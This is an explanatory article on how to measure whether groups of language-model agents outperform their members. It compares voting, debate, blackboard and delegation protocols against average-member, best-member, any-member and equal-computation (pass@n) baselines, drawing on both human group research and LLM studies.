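# Collective intelligence in groups of language-model agents: how to measure whether a group is smarter than its members

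## What a group of language-model agents is

A group of language-model agents is a set of AI programs that work on one task and return one joint result. Researchers have built groups whose members vote on an answer, argue about it, write to shared notes, or take on parts of a job under a manager. They hope the group will solve problems that its members would fail alone, an ability called collective intelligence in the study of human groups. Researchers have to measure whether a given group has this ability, and the result depends a good deal on what they compare the group with.

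### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of every token it could add next. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process to build an answer. Generating each token takes computation, so researchers often measure a model's work by the number of tokens it generates. The text the model can use when computing the probabilities is called its context, which has a maximum length. Beyond this context, the model can draw only on what it learned in training.

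One model gives different answers to the same question mainly because of sampling, which means drawing tokens by chance. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so two runs should produce identical text. Commercial services still return varying text at that setting, as the AI company Thinking Machines points out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines wants large language models to give consistent answers every time* names server load as one cause. A single different token early in a calculation can change the rest of it. Ten runs of one model are therefore ten separate but related attempts.

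An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a model that reads the history of its actions and their results, chooses the next action, such as searching the web or running code, and adds the result to the history. When the history outgrows the context window, the software shortens it. Many experiments on groups use simpler agents, which have no tools and only write an answer that they may then revise.

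Two agents can run the same model and still be separate, because each has its own context. Neither has access to what the other has found until the other sends it in a message. Kim and colleagues still count an agent that criticises and rewrites its own draft as a single agent, because all the reasoning happens in one loop.

### Five protocols and one question

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a group's organisation as the rule that determines which messages each agent writes and reads. This rule and the way the group settles on its joint answer make up the group's protocol. An arithmetic question from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows how protocols differ. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How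 many gems does it hold? There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the answer is 595.

The simplest protocol is a majority vote. Suppose three agents answer the question without seeing each other's work, and their answers are 595, 595 and 225. The group returns 595, the most common answer. If two agents had made the same mistake, the group would have returned their wrong answer.

In a debate, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise. Du and colleagues show a run of the gem question between two copies of one model. The first agent set up the equation wrongly, tried some values and settled on 225, while the second found 595. Each then received the other's solution and an instruction to give an updated response. The first agent now had the right number of rubies but got the emeralds wrong, and changed its answer to 560. After one more exchange, both agents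 answered 595. The protocol doesn't guarantee that agents will move toward the correct answer, and the same instruction could have led the second agent to abandon it.

A third design replaces direct exchange with a shared message board, usually called a blackboard. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, took the idea from AI systems of the 1980s, which imitated human experts working around a physical blackboard. In their version a control unit, itself a language model, reads the board and selects the agents that act next. Each selected agent reads the whole board and writes to it. Some agents have fixed roles: one plans, one criticises, one deletes useless messages, and one decides whether the board already holds enough for a final answer. For the treasure chest, the planner might post the order of the sums, a second agent might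 post that there are 140 rubies, and a third might post a wrong count of emeralds. The critic would flag the error before the decider ended the round.

The board can carry requests instead of solutions. In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a main agent posted requests for information, and each helper agent decided for itself whether it could answer. The helpers replied on a separate board that only the main agent read, so that they would not influence one another.

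In delegation, one agent acts as manager: it plans the work, hands out subtasks and combines the results. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) says that the company's programming tool, Claude Code, works this way. Its main agent sends subagents to search a large codebase, and each works in its own context and returns only a condensed finding. Delegation suits the gem question badly. If a manager assigned the rubies to one subagent and the emeralds to another, the second could not finish until the first had reported, and the manager would have needed less text to do the sum itself. Delegation fits work that splits into independent parts, such as checking a program for security flaws and for gaps in its tests.

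The last protocol is layered aggregation, which *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced as Mixture of Agents. The agents in the first layer answer independently. Every agent in the next layer receives all of those answers, with a warning that some may be biased or incorrect, and writes a new one. A single agent, the aggregator, writes the final response. The paper's standard design used six models and three layers. Given 225, 560 and 595 for the chest, an aggregator would have no majority to follow, so it would have to work out which reasoning is sound. It could also write a number that appears in none of the three answers.

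*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) sorts these designs by whether any call to a model receives text from another line of work. No call does in a majority vote, or when one agent reasons at great length. At least one call does in a debate, on a shared board, under a manager or in layers. The test concerns what the protocol permits, so a debater that ignores every message still belongs to a communicating group. A design's label can be a poor guide to how it works. For example, the "independent" group in the experiments of Kim and colleagues joins its members' outputs end to end without a vote, so its low scores are weak evidence about voting.

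### Copies, different models, and who sees what

A group is homogeneous if its members are copies of one model, though the copies may have different instructions or roles, and heterogeneous if it combines different models. Copies are convenient, but they share their training and therefore many of their weaknesses. Their errors are correlated, meaning they tend to fail on the same questions. He et al. note that a vote among copies soon stops improving as the group grows.

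Different models should fail in more varied ways. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving one fixed aggregator either six answers sampled from a single model or one answer from each of six models. They scored the aggregator by how often an automatic judge preferred its response to a reference model's, corrected for length, so the score measured preference, not correctness. The score was 47.8% with one proposed answer, 56.7% with six answers from one model, and 61.3% with answers from six different models. The same paper also varied which model proposed the answers, and with WizardLM as the proposer the score was 63.8%, higher than with the mixed group. A later analysis, which *VeriMoA* (2025) summarises, found that results tracked the quality of the proposed answers more closely than their diversity. Adding a different model also changes the quality of the proposed answers, so an experiment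 on diversity has to separate the two effects.

How information is distributed among the agents matters at least as much. In the runs described so far, every agent saw the whole question. Suppose instead that one agent knows only that there are 175 diamonds, another only that there are 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and a third only that there are twice as many emeralds as rubies. None can answer alone, and voting on their guesses would not help. If each agent shares its fact with the others, any of them can work out the total.

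Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves the general form of this contrast. If the members' private material contains no information about the answer beyond what they all already have, exchanging messages cannot add any, whatever the protocol. Communication may still help, because a model that works longer on the same text often does better, but it should then be compared with other ways of using computation, such as drawing more samples. When the facts are split among the agents, messages can give an agent information it could not have worked out, but the agents still have to disclose the right facts, pass them on intact and combine them correctly.

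Information is split among agents in practical tasks as well as in laboratory experiments. Salemi and colleagues worked with collections of data files too large and too varied for one agent to handle well, so they gave each helper agent its own cluster of files. Groups like this exist partly because each agent's context is limited. Together the agents can take in more than one agent could, but each must compress what it has seen into messages.

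### Why beating one agent proves little

A group may score higher than a single agent because its members interacted well, because it used more computation, or merely because it contained a strong member.

The benefit of interaction between agents is most often confused with the benefit of extra computation. A debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds makes roughly *K* × *T* calls to a model, where a single agent makes one. On a set of school mathematics problems, Du and colleagues found that a single agent answered 77% correctly, a majority vote of three agents 81%, and a debate among three agents over two rounds 85%, with an uncertainty of about four points on each figure. Voting, which involves no communication, therefore achieved half of the debate's apparent eight-point gain. The other half can't be credited to interaction alone, because the debaters also used more computation than the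 voters, writing six answers instead of three and reading one another's solutions. In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the gain from interaction "collaboration gain" and the gain from extra resources "resource accumulation", and argue that the usual task scores mix the two.

A group that mixes different models can do worse than its strongest member. Han and Zhang had each agent on their blackboard run either Llama or Qwen, chosen at random. On 500 competition mathematics problems, Llama working alone and step by step got 62.2% right, and Qwen got 76.4%. The mixed group got 72.8%, which is 10.6 points above Llama but 3.6 below Qwen, so a user would have done better to ask Qwen alone. Han and Zhang also ran the blackboard with copies of a single model. The all-Qwen group got 78.6%, slightly above Qwen alone, and the all-Llama group got 58.4%, below Llama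 alone. Two models are too few to show why the same protocol helped one and hurt the other.

The three explanations can hold at the same time, and their effects can oppose each other. For example, messages may lead some agents away from correct answers, but the group will still outperform a single agent if the additional attempts more than offset that loss.

### Collective behaviour and collective intelligence

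Groups of agents also show collective behaviour, meaning patterns that a single agent cannot produce, such as converging on one answer, splitting into camps, or coming to rely on one member for information. A group is collectively intelligent if it does better than its members would working separately. Observing collective behaviour does not by itself show that a group is collectively intelligent.

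Agreement is easy to mistake for intelligence. Du and colleagues observed that their debaters almost always converged on a single answer, and described the models as relatively "agreeable". Two agents that settled on 225 gems would have agreed as fully as two that settled on 595. In Han and Zhang's experiments, all agents reached consensus on only 29.4% of the competition mathematics problems, yet the group answered 72.8% correctly. On a set of difficult science questions, the agents reached consensus more often (52.5%), but the group was right less often (54%). A group's pattern of behavior can also be harmful. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint et al. (2026) treat misalignment, a departure from what a system's developers intended, as something that can arise at the level of the group.

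Most measures for telling the two apart come from research on people. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) reviews that research and distinguishes the wisdom of crowds, which aggregates independent judgments, from a narrower sense of collective intelligence, which requires interaction. It also describes evidence for a general factor in human groups' performance across different tasks. He et al. adopt the human studies' comparison between a group and the same individuals working separately, and add the condition that both sides use the same number of tokens. This comparison is easier to run with language models than with people. A person who has solved a problem alone cannot approach it fresh in a group, but an experimenter can give a model the same question with an empty context as often as the budget allows.

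## Comparing a group with its average member, its best member and all its members

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each answer the same ten questions alone. A gets questions 1 to 6 right, B gets 1 to 4 and 7, and C gets 1 to 3, 5 and 8. None gets 9 or 10. The three then answer the questions as a group, giving one answer to each. Whether the group's score counts as good depends on which of the members' solo results a researcher compares it with.

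| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | 6 |
| B alone | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | | | | 5 |
| C alone | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | | ✓ | | | 5 |
| At least one member right | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | 8 |
| At least two members right | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | | 5 |

### Four baselines

The average member's score is the mean of the members' totals, which here is (6 + 5 + 5) / 3, or about 5.3. A user who picked one of the three agents at random could expect this score.

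The best member is the agent with the highest total over the whole test, which is A, with 6. A user would get this score by finding out which agent is strongest and sending it every question.

The best member changes from one question to the next. It is B on question 7 and C on question 8, although both are weaker than A overall. When answers are either right or wrong, choosing the best member for each question gives the any-member score, which is the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly alone. Here it is 8 out of 10. For tasks with no single right answer, such as ranking items by importance, a researcher can instead take the smallest error that any member made on each task.

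The any-member score has several names. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) calls it "At Least One Correct". *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) calls it the routing oracle, because a program that sent each question to one agent, and always picked an agent with the right answer if there was one, would get exactly this score.

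The best member's score and the any-member score use the same two operations in a different order. Let *x*(*i*, *q*) be 1 if member *i* is right on question *q* and 0 if not. Then

best member = max over *i* of [ sum over *q* of *x*(*i*, *q*) ]

any-member score = sum over *q* of [ max over *i* of *x*(*i*, *q*) ]

The any-member score is always at least as high as the best member's score. The two are equal only when one member solves every question that the others solve. Here they differ by two questions, so the group could answer at most two more questions than A just by choosing among the answers its members already have.

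A majority vote that needs two correct members gets five questions right. It misses questions 6, 7 and 8, which only one member answered correctly. The vote does worse than A, and slightly worse than the average member, although the members solved eight questions between them.

### Weak synergy, strong synergy and the gap

Psychologists who study human groups call a gain from working together synergy. A group shows weak synergy when it scores above its average member. Pappu, El and colleagues define strong synergy as matching or exceeding the best member, while Meslec and Curseu (2013), in *Too close or too far hurts*, require the group to exceed its best member. A group that tied with A at 6 would therefore show strong synergy only under the first definition.

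Suppose the group of A, B and C scores 7. This beats the members' average of 5.3 and the best member's 6, so the group shows both weak and strong synergy. It did not use everything its members knew, because they had eight right answers between them. The total doesn't show whether discussion produced an answer that no member had. The group may have solved seven of the first eight questions, in which case it only selected from its members' answers. It may instead have solved questions 1 to 5, 9 and 10, in which case it found two new answers and lost three old ones. Only the results for individual questions can distinguish these cases. A score of 9 would show that the group found at least one new answer, since at most eight could have come from the members' solo answers.

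Pappu, El and colleagues express the distance from the best member as the relative synergy gap:

relative synergy gap = (best member − group) / best member

A gap of zero means that the group matched its best member, and a positive gap means that it fell short. The gap is (6 − 5) / 6, or 17%, for the vote that scored 5, and −17% for the group that scored 7. When the score counts errors, lower is better, so the numerator becomes the group's score minus the best member's. In a survival exercise, for example, people rank 15 items by usefulness, and their error is the sum of the distances between each item's place in their ranking and its place in an expert's. If the best member's error is 20 and the group's is 30, the gap is (30 − 20) / 20, or 50%.

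Percentages from the two versions of the formula are not comparable. If the best member answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and the group answers 85 correctly, the gap is 5.6% when scored by right answers but 50% when scored by errors (10 against 15). The gaps that Pappu, El and colleagues report for ranking exercises, some above 100%, therefore can't be compared with the 6.3% to 41.1% they report for question-and-answer tests.

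The figures for those tests are also easy to misread because "best" in them means the any-member score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the team scored 28.0%, the best individual model scored 29.0%, and the any-member score was 47.5%. The team's score is 41.1% below the any-member score and 3.4% below the best individual model's. The paper's introduction describes the larger figure as underperformance relative to the "best member", and a reader could take that for the gap to the strongest model.

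The average member is a much easier baseline to beat, and its score depends on who else is in the group. Adding a fourth agent, D, that gets every question wrong lowers the average from 5.3 to 4 but leaves the best member's score unchanged. A protocol that still scores 5 now shows weak synergy. In a homogeneous group the two baselines differ only by chance, since copies of one model with the same instructions have the same expected score. In a heterogeneous group they can differ widely, which is how the mixed blackboard group of Han and Zhang could do worse than Qwen alone and still beat the average of its two models.

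Human groups often fail to outperform either their average member or their best member. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) asked 146 students to imagine surviving a plane crash in northern Canada and to rank 12 items by importance, first alone and then in 48 groups of about three. After the rankings were rescored so that higher meant better, groups averaged 0.21 points below their members' mean and 5.50 points below their best member, so the typical group did about as well as its average member and clearly worse than its best.

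Meslec and colleagues also ran the exercise with 333 students, 15 items and groups of about four. Some groups had used an analogy to work out a rule, which was to find their most capable member and improve on that person's ranking. These groups scored on average 3.05 points above their best member, while groups in two other conditions scored on average 2.47 and 1.36 points below theirs. Results varied widely within each condition, with standard deviations of around nine points, so the rule raised the average but did not guarantee that any one group would beat its best member.

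The gap in performance between the best member and the rest may matter too. In the first of two studies, Meslec and Curseu found that some gap helped groups achieve weak and strong synergy, but that too large a gap hindered them. In the second study, they found this pattern only for weak synergy.

### Truth-wins: the any-member score as a model of a group

The any-member score began as a theory of how groups solve puzzles. In 1932, Marjorie Shaw gave three transport puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. The groups did much better, which Shaw attributed to members correcting one another. In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) asked whether a group of four might solve more puzzles simply because it has four chances to include someone who can solve them.

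Their Model A assumes just that. A group succeeds if at least one member could have succeeded alone, and discussion neither helps nor harms. Later researchers called this rule truth-wins, since it implies that the group adopts a right answer as soon as anyone has it. If a person drawn at random solves a given puzzle with probability *p*, all *k* members of a group fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the group therefore succeeds with probability

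*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Lorge and Solomon put the success rates of Shaw's individuals into the formula and compared the results with what the groups had done.

| Puzzle | Solved alone | Predicted for groups of four | Solved by groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands crossing a river | 3 of 21 | 46% | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 0% | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 | 33% | 2 of 5 (40%) |

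For the husbands puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, chance alone would produce a larger excess over the prediction about 40% of the time, so Lorge and Solomon kept the model. For the missionaries puzzle, the figure was about 3%, and they rejected it. With only five groups, the test would miss all but a large effect of discussion. The analysis shows that Shaw's explanation was unnecessary for two of the puzzles, but not that it was false.

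Lorge and Solomon also tested only whether groups did better than Model A. They did not expect an "unable majority" to stop an able minority from solving the problem. This assumption is unsafe for groups of language models, as the vote among A, B and C shows.

The formula applies to one question at a time. Suppose everyone solves one puzzle and nobody solves another. The average success rate is 50%, and putting that average into the formula gives 87.5% for groups of three, but truth-wins groups would solve only one of the two puzzles. The same overestimate occurs on a whole test when members fail on the same questions. If the errors of A, B and C were independent, all three would miss 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 of the questions, or one in ten, and the any-member score would be 9. The actual score is 8 because all three fail on questions 9 and 10. An experimenter with language models can avoid the problem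 by running every member on every question and counting the questions that at least one solves.

In all three of Shaw's puzzles, the groups did at least a little better than Model A predicted. To explain the difference, Lorge and Solomon proposed Model B, which divides a puzzle into stages. The jealous husbands puzzle, for example, first requires the insight that the boat should carry only one couple, and the crossings after that are repetitive. A person who has the insight but would fail at the crossings can succeed together with someone who lacks the insight but could manage the crossings. Lorge and Solomon supposed that 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. Groups of four would then succeed 61% of the time, almost exactly as observed. But they had chosen three of these shares to fit the result, so the agreement doesn't test the model.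 They proposed testing it by giving people who failed at the first stage the same puzzle with that stage already solved.

Model B matters when interpreting a group score above the any-member score. A group with such a score has produced a complete answer that no member produced alone. It may have done so by combining parts that different members already had, without any member reasoning better than before.

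### The assembly bonus effect and 222 student groups

In 1964, Collins and Guetzkow gave the gain from working together another name, the assembly bonus effect. A group shows this effect if it performs better than any individual member and better than any combination of the members' separate efforts. These two baselines became the subject of a long dispute.

In 1989, Michaelsen, Watson and Black thought they had found that groups in classrooms outperform their best members. Their students took a test of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions alone and then immediately retook it as a group, and both results counted towards the course grade. Of 222 groups, 215 had a higher total than their best member. Earlier laboratory studies had mostly used strangers with little at stake, whereas these students had worked together before and had a reason to do well.

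Tindale and Larson objected in 1992 that a group can beat its best member on the total without ever doing better than its members' separate answers combined. In the ten-question example, a group that only recognised right answers would score 8, two more than A, and would count among the 215. Tindale and Larson therefore compared groups with truth-wins question by question, and the groups never reached that standard. *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance* (Tindale, Larson and colleagues, 1992) records the exchange. Tindale and Larson used computer simulations and new data to argue that the classroom groups had performed like ordinary laboratory groups. Michaelsen and three colleagues replied that the simulations were incorrect, that the new data were too limited, and that the critics had overstated what laboratory groups can do. Tindale and Larson then restated their position.

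Despite the objection, the count of 215 is good evidence of strong synergy on total scores. It is poor evidence of an assembly bonus in the full sense, because a total cannot show that a group went beyond its members' combined answers. In *Explanations of Individual-Group Performance Differences*, Stasson and Bradshaw (1995) similarly found that groups beat their best member on the total but often failed to reach the best member's level on single questions. They explained this partly by the fact that members knew different things and could make up for what others didn't know.

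Another weakness of the classroom design is that the groups answered questions every member had just worked through, so some of their gain may have come from a second attempt. A control in which individuals retook the test alone would have measured the gain from retaking it.

Later classroom studies had mixed results on whether groups surpass their best members. *When Is Team Exam Performance a Better Measure of Learning* describes student teams that scored higher on exams than any of their members, but *To be or not to be part of a team* cites two studies in which a sizable number of students had individually outperformed the teams they later joined.

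How a group compares with its best member depends a lot on the task. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) reports a code-breaking experiment in which people worked out which letter stood for which number by proposing equations and receiving feedback. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone. The people working alone were not members of the groups, so the groups had no advantage from a second attempt.

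Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School gave 20 tasks to 1,231 people, who worked alone or in groups of three or six. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Do Teams Outperform Individuals*, group results ranged from trailing the strongest individual by a factor of three to outperforming that individual by 60%. Groups did well at building words from letters, where everyone can see that a solution is right, and struggled to write and choose the best advertising slogan. A claim that groups do or don't beat their best member should therefore specify the task.

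### Luck and hindsight in the baselines

Researchers usually identify the best member by picking the highest score after the test, but that score is partly luck. If three copies of one model each have a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on a ten-question test, each copy's expected score is 5, but the highest of the three scores will average about 6.3. A group that was just as good as its members would therefore seem more than a point worse than its "best member". The effect shrinks on longer tests. With 100 questions, the highest score averages about 54, which is 4 percentage points above the true level, compared with 13 on the ten-question test.

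To avoid picking a member that was merely lucky, researchers can choose the best member on one set of questions and compare it with the group on another, or average many solo runs before choosing. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues did the first for one of their controls, using the member with the highest accuracy on training problems. Choosing in hindsight can also inflate the group's score. A researcher who tries ten protocols and reports the best should run that protocol again on new questions.

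Luck raises the any-member score even more, because the score counts every lucky answer by any member. If three agents guess at random on multiple-choice questions with four options, at least one of them will be right 58% of the time. A group of such agents would fall far short of its any-member score without ignoring any knowledge, because its members had none. The score is more informative when questions require short free-form answers, which are hard to guess.

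A user also can't get the any-member score just by running the agents, because choosing A's answer on question 6 and B's on question 7 requires knowing which of them is right each time. A user who already knew that would not need the agents. Researchers call a chooser with this knowledge an oracle. In practice, a group has to rely on signs of correctness, such as how sure each member is.

The psychologist Asher Koriat tested confidence as a guide to who is right by pairing people who did not talk to each other and taking the more confident partner's answer to each question. *When are two heads better than one* (Jarrett, 2012) reports that this did better over a series of questions than always following the partner with the better overall record. On questions that most people got wrong, however, it did worse than the better partner. In the study's abstract, reproduced by MindBlog (2012), Koriat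 explains that confidence depends on how widely people share an answer, not on how accurate it is. Choosing by confidence can therefore close some of the gap between the best member's score and the any-member score, but on misleading questions it lowers the group's score below that of its best member.

Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues report results for two teams of language models, one that scored below its any-member score and one that scored above it. The first averaged 72.8% on tests of knowledge and logic, above its best member's 65.9% but below its any-member score of 79.6%. The second averaged 66.7% on mathematics and physics, above both its best member (48.8%) and its any-member score (59.0%). The any-member score is therefore a ceiling only for groups that choose among their members' solo answers, and a group that works out new answers can exceed it.

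Even then, "new" means only that no member found the answer in the solo attempts the researchers ran. Suppose A solves question 9 one time in three and happened to miss it in its solo attempt. The group may get it right because its protocol gave A more tries, and a single agent with the same number of tries might have done as well. Researchers check this with pass@*n*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts is correct, choosing *n* so that the attempts use as much computation as the group.

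## Comparing at equal computation

A language model working alone can score higher by reasoning for longer, or by answering several times and taking a majority vote. A group gets these benefits simply because each member writes its own reasoning and answer.

Longer reasoning can greatly improve an agent's score. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents questions that require combining several facts. The agents averaged 29.0% with a limit of 100 reasoning tokens, 41.8% with a limit of 1,000 and 42.7% with a limit of 5,000. If a group used 1,000 tokens and beat an agent that used 100, the extra tokens could account for its whole lead.

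### The equal-budget ladder

He and colleagues remove this advantage with a test they call the equal-budget ladder. They run the group's model alone many times, with no messages between the runs, and calculate the average number of tokens a solo agent generates. Dividing the group's tokens by this average gives *n*, the number of solo agents that would together generate as many tokens as the group. If a solo agent averages 2,000 tokens and a three-member debate generates 10,000, then *n* is 5, so they compare the debate with five solo agents instead of three. In one of their experiments, four agents that negotiated over who should read which messages generated as many tokens as 21 solo agents.

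They then compare the group's score with three baselines:

- Level 1: the group scores above one solo agent.
- Level 2: the group scores above the majority vote of *n* solo agents.
- Level 3: the group scores above pass@*n*, the chance that at least one of *n* solo agents is right.

To calculate pass@*n*, researchers apply Lorge and Solomon's truth-wins formula to each question and average the results. If one agent has a chance *p*(*q*) of answering question *q* correctly, then

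pass@*n* = average over *q* of [1 − (1 − *p*(*q*))^*n*]

Suppose a solo agent has a 0.9 chance of solving each question in one half of a test and a 0.1 chance in the other half.

| Solo agents | At least one right, easy half | At least one right, hard half | pass@*n*, whole test | Majority vote, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.271 | 0.635 | 0.500 |
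| 5 | 1.000 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 0.500 |

The last column assumes that a vote succeeds only when more than half of the agents are right. Under that assumption, voting's gains on the easy questions exactly cancel its losses on the hard ones. A three-member group that scores 0.66 beats both the single agent and the vote, but whether it reaches level 3 depends on how many tokens it used. The group beats pass@3 by 0.025 if it used as many tokens as three solo agents, but falls 0.045 short of pass@5 if it used as many as five.

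He and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing among *n* independent answers can exceed pass@*n*. The chosen answer can be right only if at least one of the *n* answers is right, so on any question the rule's chance of success is at most the chance that some agent succeeds. Averaging over the questions gives pass@*n* as the upper limit. The proof covers any method of choosing, including votes, choices based on confidence, and a judge that reads all the reasoning. A group at level 3 must also have passed the two lower levels, because voting and always taking the first agent's answer are both ways of choosing among the answers.

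The proof does not apply to an aggregator that reads five wrong solutions and writes a correct sixth. It also does not apply to a single agent that spends the whole budget on one long chain of reasoning, so such an agent might have done as well as a group that reaches level 3. A group that misses level 3 can still be worth using, because a user without an oracle can't achieve pass@*n* either. Most users mainly need to know whether the group beats the vote.

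The difficulty of reaching level 3 depends on the task. Adding an agent to a group of *n* raises pass@*n* by the average of *p*(*q*)(1 − *p*(*q*))^*n*, which shrinks as *n* grows. In the example, the second agent adds 0.09 and the fifth adds 0.033. When solo agents do well, pass@*n* soon approaches its maximum, which leaves a group little room to exceed it. When they rarely succeed, pass@*n* stays low because it cannot exceed *n* times one agent's score. This fits the main results of He and colleagues, in which established protocols did not beat the vote when every member saw the same question, but groups exceeded pass@*n* when members shared facts that each held separately.

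Researchers have to estimate these chances from a pool of solo runs. Suppose 8 of 32 runs answered a question correctly. The chance that three runs drawn from the pool are all wrong is (24/32) × (23/31) × (22/30), or 0.408, so pass@3 for that question is 0.592. He et al. calculate this for every question and interpolate when *n* is not a whole number. When a group's budget exceeds the number of runs in the pool, they leave level 3 ungraded.

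### Better answers or lower cost

The group's margin is its score minus pass@*n*. A new protocol can improve the margin by giving more right answers or by using fewer tokens, which lowers the baseline. He and colleagues separate the two effects. For a new protocol X and a reference protocol R, with scores *Y* and budgets *n*,

change in margin = (*Y*(X) − *Y*(R)) + (pass@*n*(R) − pass@*n*(X))

The first bracket is the gain from higher accuracy and the second is the gain from using less computation. Suppose an earlier version of the three-member group scored 0.62 and used as much computation as five solo agents, while the new version scores 0.66 and uses as much as three. The margin rises from −0.085 to +0.025. Better answers account for 0.04 of this 0.11 improvement, and the reduction in computation accounts for 0.07. A score of 0.66 would still miss level 3 if the group used as much computation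 as the earlier version, so the new version needed the reduction as well as the better answers.

Differences in computation can matter more than differences in accuracy in real experiments too. He and colleagues compared a group whose members had assigned places in a tree with one that had to organise itself. The tree's margin was 0.287 higher, and 0.162 of that came from using less computation, equivalent to 10.8 solo agents instead of 44.4.

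### Which resource to hold equal

Output tokens are easy to count, but they leave out the computation spent on reading. Debaters read one another's solutions at every round, while solo agents read only the question. He and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison for groups of a small model, counting total tokens, members and calls to the model. On the tests where the vote and pass@*n* gave different baselines, no group exceeded pass@*n*, whichever count was used. Tokens are a poorer measure for heterogeneous groups, because a large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one.

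Equal token limits do not guarantee equal token use. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, allowed each protocol 960 tokens per question. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, the median three-sample vote used between 26 and 117 tokens, depending on the model, while the median two-agent debate used between 422 and 518. With Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models, debate scored 43.7% and the vote scored 40.3%, but debate's higher token use could explain this lead.

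Thinking tokens are the tokens a model writes as intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. Matching them focuses the comparison on reasoning, but commercial services may not report them reliably. When Tran and Kiela allowed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 10,000 thinking tokens, the service reported using 1,687 on average, but they estimated that the reasoning it displayed came to about 359. They could not tell how much reasoning was hidden, so they matched the token limits they requested.

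Monetary cost combines reading and writing into one figure and reflects the prices of different models, but it also depends on how a provider charges for text that a model has already processed. A model can store the intermediate results of its reading and reuse them later in the same conversation, whereas separate agents may each have to process the shared text again. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) estimated that running one automatically designed protocol on a set of school mathematics problems cost $1.13 with separate agents and $0.70 when one agent carried out all the steps in a single conversation. The single-agent estimate assumes ideal reuse, so the actual cost could be higher.

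Elapsed time can give a different ranking. Xu and colleagues timed a small Qwen model on programming problems. The protocol took 55.0 seconds per problem with separate calls and 53.5 seconds in one conversation. A more compact protocol took 4.3 seconds with separate calls and 4.8 seconds in one conversation. Reusing stored results offset the longer history of the single conversation but didn't make it consistently faster. Such times depend on the hardware and how many calls can run at once.

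A researcher can also hold resources per agent equal by giving every agent the same context window and the same number of tool actions, whether it works alone or in a group. This is realistic when each agent has a fixed limit. But a group of ten then has up to ten times the total resources of a solo agent, so a better result from the group does not by itself show that interaction helped.

### One agent with the group's thinking budget

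Tran and Kiela tested whether one agent could do as well as a group given the same thinking budget. They used questions from FRAMES and four-step questions from MuSiQue. In such questions, each fact helps identify the next, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. The models were Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters.

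The single agent could use the whole thinking budget in one call, while the groups had to divide it. In the sequential protocol, a planner broke the question into steps, agents carried them out one after another, and an aggregator wrote the answer. A second protocol gave separate subtasks to agents working in parallel. A third gave the full question to a fact extractor, a sceptic and two solvers. In a fourth, two agents debated, and in a fifth, a judge chose among independent answers.

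The table gives average accuracy, in percent, across the four models and both sets of questions.

| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Judge of independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
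| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

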